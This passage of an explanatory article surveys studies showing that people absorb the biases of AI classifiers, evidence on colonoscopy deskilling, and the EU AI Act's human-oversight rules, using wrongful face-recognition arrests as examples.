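Another 50 people then did the task. They judged 150 groups alone and answered "more sad" for 49.9% of them. For each of the next 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first answers also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first 50 trials with the network to 61.4% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group, so they weren't copying it. They had become more inclined to see sadness, which looks like a shift in the decision criterion.

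The participants had little chance to discover that the network was biased, because they knew only that it had been trained for the task and were never given the right answers. Radiologists sometimes get a biopsy result or CT scan that shows whether their reading was correct, which should slow this kind of drift, but they get no such result for most images.

### Why noisy labels make a bias grow

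The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so unreliable. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training the same network on four sets of labels. The last two columns give the share of "more sad" answers above 50%, in percentage points:

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True labels, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
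| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

Training rewards the network for agreeing with the labels. When the labels match the faces closely, the network does best by using the faces. When the labels are random and 53% of them happen to be "more sad", the faces don't help, so the network learns to always answer "more sad". That agrees with 53% of the labels, whereas answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time would agree with only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%.

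When a group of faces has an obvious mood, most people judge it correctly, and the network learns to do the same. When the mood is ambiguous, people's answers split almost evenly, with slightly more choosing "more sad", but the network firmly answers "more sad" every time. This amplification should matter most for categories on which annotators often disagree, such as atelectasis on chest X-rays.

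Reducing a score to a label therefore causes part of the problem. A well-calibrated score would average about 53% over all the groups, the same as the people. Showing people the score might pass on less of the bias, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Human partners and false descriptions

Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment without a network. Fifty people saw 100 of the original answers and then judged ten new groups of faces on their own. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. Another fifty people then worked with this group's answers in place of the network's, and their own answers didn't drift.

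This comparison alone can't show that people resist learning bias from each other, because the human partners were much less biased than the network. Two more groups, also of 50 people, received a false description of their partner. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI system.

| Answers came from | Participants believed they came from | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad", first to last block |
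|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | a person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | a person | 11.3% | no clear drift (51.5% on average) |

Both the content of the answers and what people believed about their source contributed to the drift. The belief had by far the larger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. But in the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, it made no difference whether a label supposedly came from a computer or a human. The tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to say how much the drift in a real workplace would depend on what people think of the software.

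### Consistent errors, random errors and accurate advice

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they worked with three simple programs for 30 trials each, in varying order. One program was always correct. Another's answers were about 25 percentage points too high on average. The third's answers were right on average but varied widely, and its typical error was as large as the biased program's. People again gave their own estimate before seeing the program's.

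| | Average overestimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| With the accurate program | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| With the biased program | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| With the scattered program | 1.2 | 14.4 |

The biased program raised people's estimates by about 2 points, and the scattered one had no clear effect. People seem to learn errors that always go in the same direction, while random errors cancel out. This is a problem for classifiers that rely on shortcuts, because a shortcut produces the same mistake repeatedly.

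The accurate program cut people's errors by about a tenth. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because people improved more with the accurate program than with the other two. When separate groups of 50 people each worked with only one program for five blocks of trials, the effects grew over time. The biased program raised estimates by 5.0 points on average, and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points, although practice may account for some of that reduction.

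People also reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large relative to people's usual variation. Asking overseers is therefore a poor way to find out whether the software has changed their judgement.

A last experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. Participants were shown six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man in 32.4% of trials before seeing the generated pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants saw each set of three pictures for only 1.5 seconds and didn't have to make any decision about them, so people may pick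 up a bias even without asking a system for advice.

All of these measurements took place during the session or right after it. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the effects last.

### Errors that remain after the software is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, kept testing participants after taking away the advice of a supposed AI system. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. For the other half, the reverse was true. The system's advice was always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and correct for all others.

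The table gives the share of these 40/60 samples that people misjudged in two experiments, each with nearly 200 people:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: software, then none | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no software in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: software, then none | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no software, then software | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the software kept making its mistake after they stopped using it, at least three times as often as people who had never seen its advice. They made almost no mistakes on the other samples, so they hadn't just become careless. Doing the task well alone first did not protect people from the mistake when they later used the software.

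Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely while they had help and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the advice. Results from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells support the second explanation. These samples have no right answer and appeared only in the unaided phase, so the software had never given advice on them. In experiment 2, people who had used the software put 58% of these samples in the category it had wrongly given for other samples, compared with 43% for people who had not used it.

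Most participants knew that the software made errors, and in experiment 3, 81% said they had noticed some. But people can know that a system is sometimes wrong and still not know which of their own habits came from it.

Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term". Their experiments don't show this, because the unaided phase was part of the same experimental task and lasted only 25 or 40 samples. In experiment 2 the error rate had already halved. The participants were students and online volunteers who had learned the rule minutes earlier, so they had much less to unlearn than a pathologist with 20 years of practice.

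A warning may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students did the same task. With the software on, those who had first read that 20% of the advice was wrong misjudged 13% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% was correct and 29% for those who had read nothing about accuracy. With it off, the three groups misjudged 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were not statistically significant. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and biases reduced the carry-over, but people who had the warning and the software still made more errors than people who worked alone.

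### Pictures that mislead people and networks alike

A network can also shift what people report seeing without teaching them anything. The calculation behind a gradient heat map can be used to change each pixel slightly to raise a network's score for "cat", even in a photograph of something else. Such changes can make an ordinary network confidently mislabel the image, and researchers long assumed that they would not affect people.

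Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that people are slightly sensitive to small image changes designed to mislead classifiers. They showed people two versions of a photograph, altered towards different categories, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither did. Someone unaffected by the changes would choose each version half the time. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

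In the same year, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo found much larger effects using networks trained on altered images to make them harder to fool. Image changes computed from these networks often altered the category people reported, and could steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen. Changes of the same size computed from ordinary networks had little effect on people. The two studies are compatible, because a forced choice between two versions of an image can reveal a preference far too weak to change how someone labels a single image.

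Both studies found only immediate responses to an altered image, so they are not evidence that using a classifier changes how people see later, unaltered images. They do show that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, so someone who tampers with an image to fool a classifier could sometimes bias the human reviewer in the same direction.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like an adenoma. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

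Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

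The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the boxes become less focused and less motivated without them, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

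But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to this increased workload as a possible cause. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

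The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. If the patients were comparable and the software helped, detection with AI should have risen. A change in patients or workload would explain lower rates both with and without AI, but so would doctors becoming less careful whether or not they were using it.

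Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Regression to the mean could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall drop, since nobody had picked the four centres for their high rates.

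The doctors' short exposure to AI is another reason for doubt. They averaged about 39 examinations each with AI (734 in total), plus some of the first 100 at each centre, which the researchers left out. Doctors with decades of practice probably wouldn't lose the ability to recognise an adenoma that quickly. It is more plausible that they looked less hard, which might be easier to reverse.

If the drop is real, it also affects how to interpret randomised trials of the software, which compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same doctors. In the Polish centres, that comparison would show AI raising adenoma detection from 22.4% to 25.3% of patients, even though the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% before they had the software.

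### Later studies of colonoscopy

No later study has repeated the Polish design and found the same drop. The closest test is Norwegian. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

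| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate of finding polyps without the software afterwards differed reliably from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this interval, but its own interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so both results are consistent with a modest loss.

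The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their measure would also miss a decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the study provides little evidence about each of them.

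From 2021 to 2023, a Japanese hospital used adenoma detection software in half of its examination rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in detection in the rooms without it. In those rooms, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the rest showed no clear change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors' ordinary experience over three years could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team says that studies of lost skill differ too much in length, population and method to allow a firm conclusion.

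*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six doctors in Kraków did after training. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the three who had trained without it in 30.3%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training with AI kept beginners from acquiring the skill. The researchers think that frequent alerts during training taught careful habits, and the AI-trained doctors did take slightly longer over each examination. But with only three doctors in each group, one or two naturally careful doctors could produce the whole difference, however many patients they examined.

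van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that what looks like lost skill may be a sensible reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the boxes might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter goes too far in saying that the Polish study shows this happening, since the study didn't measure where doctors directed their attention. Replying to the letter and others, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

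The most informative trial would randomly assign doctors, not just patients, to work with or without the software for several months and then compare how well the two groups perform without it. Changes in workload, season or patients would affect both groups equally.

Hospitals can watch for a decline without waiting for that trial. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off. Sánchez also wants both kinds of performance measured directly. An auditor needs about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, which is more than most doctors do in several months. Testing doctors on stored videos with known adenomas would be quicker, because most real patients have nothing to find.

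## What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require human oversight of many perceptual classifiers, including diagnostic software and police face recognition. Overseers must be aware of the danger of automation bias, but the Act doesn't state how many wrong labels they have to catch. Its most specific requirement is that two people confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it. Wrongful arrests in the United States suggest that this would help only if the two people do more than look at the same photographs.

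### Article 14

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or sells a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. The uses listed in Annex III include remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their involvement, for example from camera footage.

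Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable an overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
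- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever tools are available
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

It is much harder for an inspector to check whether a radiologist is aware of automation bias than to check for a stop button. Awareness may not be enough either, since warnings and training have had mixed results in experiments. Article 14 also doesn't require evidence that an interpretation tool, such as a heat map, helps anyone catch errors.

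Article 14 also does not require a person to review every output. Software like Vara's, which clears some mammograms without a radiologist reading them, could presumably comply if people monitor its results at each site.

The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A country could therefore drop the second check for police searches in which a false match can lead to an arrest.

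### The deployer's duties and the right to an explanation

Deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep its logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Breast-screening logs need to be kept much longer, because a cancer that the software missed may take two years to appear. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing an output or requires a correction to reach everyone who saw the original alert, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

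Police who search recorded images for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for a first search to identify a possible suspect if the search is based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. In either case, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output". It isn't clear how much they need beyond the output. A detective who compares the suspect's photograph with the software's match and agrees with it could argue that the decision no longer rests on the output alone.

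Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes this as an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most uses listed in Annex III but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so most patients can't use it to find out why software flagged their X-ray.

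This kind of explanation doesn't have to describe the network's features, and a suspect may not need it to. It would be more useful to know that a face search produced the suspect's name, which picture the police searched with, and what other evidence they have. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that people must learn enough to recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision.

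### When the rules apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems inside regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

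Other systems put on the market before the rules apply to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A police force that buys face recognition software before December 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply, and a private hospital could keep using older diagnostic software indefinitely.

The start date for the right to an explanation is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, which predates the amendment, gives 2 August 2026, and the amendment doesn't appear to have changed this. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

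The EU justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases like "effectively overseen" into something a company can follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. Whether or not the Act demands too much, the extra time is useful only if the standards bodies use it to decide what effective oversight means.

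### What a face search returns

A face recognition network turns a photograph of a face into a vector, much as CLIP does with an image. To search for a suspect, the software compares the suspect's vector with the vector of every face in a database and ranks the faces by similarity. The operator sees the closest matches, or all those above a similarity threshold.

The number of wrong candidates grows with the size of the database:

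expected look-alikes = number of other people in the database × chance that a different person's face passes the threshold.

If the chance that a stranger looks enough like the culprit to match is one in a million, a database of 10 million people will produce about 10 look-alikes, and a database of a billion will produce about 1,000. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but Clearview AI does have a database of billions of photographs from the internet. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the best candidate will tend to look more like the culprit in a larger database.

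A reviewer compares two faces that the software has selected for their resemblance. Everyday experience of telling strangers apart is a poor guide to this task, because random strangers seldom look so similar. The reviewer also knows that the software suggested a match. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a "same person" label made people more inclined to judge that two faces matched.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

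In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed. According to techyes, a detective had run a grainy image from the shop's video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driving licence photo as a possible match. The police showed a lineup containing that photo to a security guard who hadn't witnessed the theft. The guard picked Williams, the police obtained a warrant, and Williams spent 30 hours in detention.

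The guard was repeating the software's comparison, although the lineup looked like independent confirmation. Williams's photo was in the lineup because it resembled the thief's image, and the other photos had not been through the same search. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a lineup went wrong in this way.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The ACLU of Michigan, which represented him, lists the main changes. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo lineup. They may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. A federal court can enforce the agreement for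 four years.

The settlement also requires examiners to tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* page. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) required the police to audit, within 180 days, every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. They had to inform the prosecutor of any case in which they had no evidence beyond the software's lead and a lineup.

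Detroit had already tried adding reviewers after the Williams case. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department says it created a policy with "three independent sign offs". Yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. It isn't known how carefully anyone carried out the sign-offs in that case. But the settlement's requirement for evidence from outside the search addresses the problem more directly than another sign-off would.

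### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

The best-documented recent case began with bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Surveillance cameras filmed a woman using a fake military ID to withdraw money. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched Clearview's database using the photo on a fake ID, and the software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

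West Fargo's detectives decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the lead with Fargo. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explains in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had searched with the surveillance pictures too. He points out that the photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it.

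A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's licence photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detective reportedly wrote that her face, body type and hairstyle appeared to match the suspect's (PPC Land). Lipps's lawsuit alleges that she and the suspect differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

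Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail. According to her complaint, some of that time was due to an unrelated probation matter in Tennessee, so the false match may not be the only reason she was held so long. The case collapsed after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She was released on Christmas Eve.

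In March 2026, Zibolski announced that Fargo's police would stop using West Fargo's system, send surveillance photos to a state centre with trained staff, and report every face recognition identification to a commander each month (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Fargo denies her claims and has asked the judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

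### Would a second reviewer have helped?

If the EU's two-person rule had applied in Fargo, a second detective could have looked at the same pictures and agreed with the first. Both could even have been right that the photo on the ID looked like Lipps. But the police needed to know where she was when the crimes took place, and they couldn't have learned that by comparing faces.

The case of Kimberlee Williams, which is unrelated to the Detroit case, comes closer to testing the rule. Yu and Wessler recount that police in three Maryland counties sought a woman who had made fraudulent bank withdrawals. Somebody on an email list for investigators ran a face search and named Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Detectives relied on that lead and on their own comparison of the photographs, and she spent six months in jail. Several people accepted the match, but not independently, because a bank investigator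 told police in two of the counties, without mentioning the software, that the culprit had been "recognized" as a suspect in the third county's investigation.

These accounts come largely from lawyers for the people arrested, and they can't show how often a second look catches a false match. The ACLU knows of 14 wrongful arrests, but when a reviewer rejects a look-alike, there is no arrest to count. The accounts do show that agreement between reviewers is weak evidence when the reviewers have seen the same photographs and heard the same conclusion.

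The Act's wording would allow a stronger rule. "Separately" could mean that neither reviewer knows the other's answer, and "verified" could mean checking the match against evidence other than faces, as Detroit must now do. American courts may also push police to seek such evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

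### Does mandatory oversight protect the system?

The technology policy researcher Ben Green argued in 2021 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. The rules expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes without adding too many of their own, which people are generally unable to do. But the promise of oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

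Police face recognition fits this argument fairly well. Osorio points out in his complaint that his local police department's own policy treated a match only as a lead. Yu and Wessler note that such policies and warnings are common and that false arrests have continued. A department with such a policy can keep the software and blame each false arrest on a detective who ignored the policy.

But at least some of the detectives in these cases had a feasible task. It may be unreasonable to expect a detective to reject a close look-alike by eye, but Fargo's police could have checked whether Lipps had travelled to North Dakota. Green's argument is strongest where the overseer has only the classifier's output and the data it came from, or has no time to look for more. The AI Act also gives duties to providers and deployers, so the overseer needn't take all the blame. How effective those duties are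 depends on whether anyone checks that the oversight works.

### Testing the overseers

Oversight can be tested before an organisation relies on it. This only partly answers Green, who also wants agencies to show evidence that their overseers can do the job before adopting an algorithm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button, but an organisation could pass every item even if its overseers caught no errors.

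In a test, the organisers would plant known errors and measure how many the overseers catch, whether they intervene when they should, and how often they overturn a correct output.

For face recognition, the organisers could run 200 searches and show reviewers the top candidate from each. In 100 searches the candidate is the culprit. In the other 100 the organisers have removed the culprit from the database, so the candidate is a look-alike. The results might be:

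| | Culprits confirmed | Look-alikes confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Second reviewer | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Both reviewers | 70 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would confirm only about 9 of the look-alikes. In these invented results they both confirm 24, because they mistake the same resemblances for matches. The second reviewer rejects only 6 of the first reviewer's 30 false matches, and also rejects 10 culprits whom the first had confirmed.

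The result also depends on how often the culprit is in the database. If the culprit is there in only one search in five, the pair would confirm about 14 culprits and 19 look-alikes in every 100 searches. Most of the confirmed matches would be wrong, even though two people had approved each one.

The same test could compare procedures, for example by hiding the software's similarity score or the first reviewer's answer. To cover the failures in Fargo, it would also need case files in which the search used the wrong picture or the suspect lived a thousand miles away, and it would need to record whether anyone looked for other evidence. A drill could then check whether the officers who might make the arrest learn that a match was rejected.

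Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are expensive and need people who can run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after the software or staff change. Overseers may also be more alert when they know they are being tested. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with checklists and adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt. For police face recognition, a checklist will nearly always leave doubt, because it can show that two people signed a form but not whether either can tell a culprit from a look-alike.
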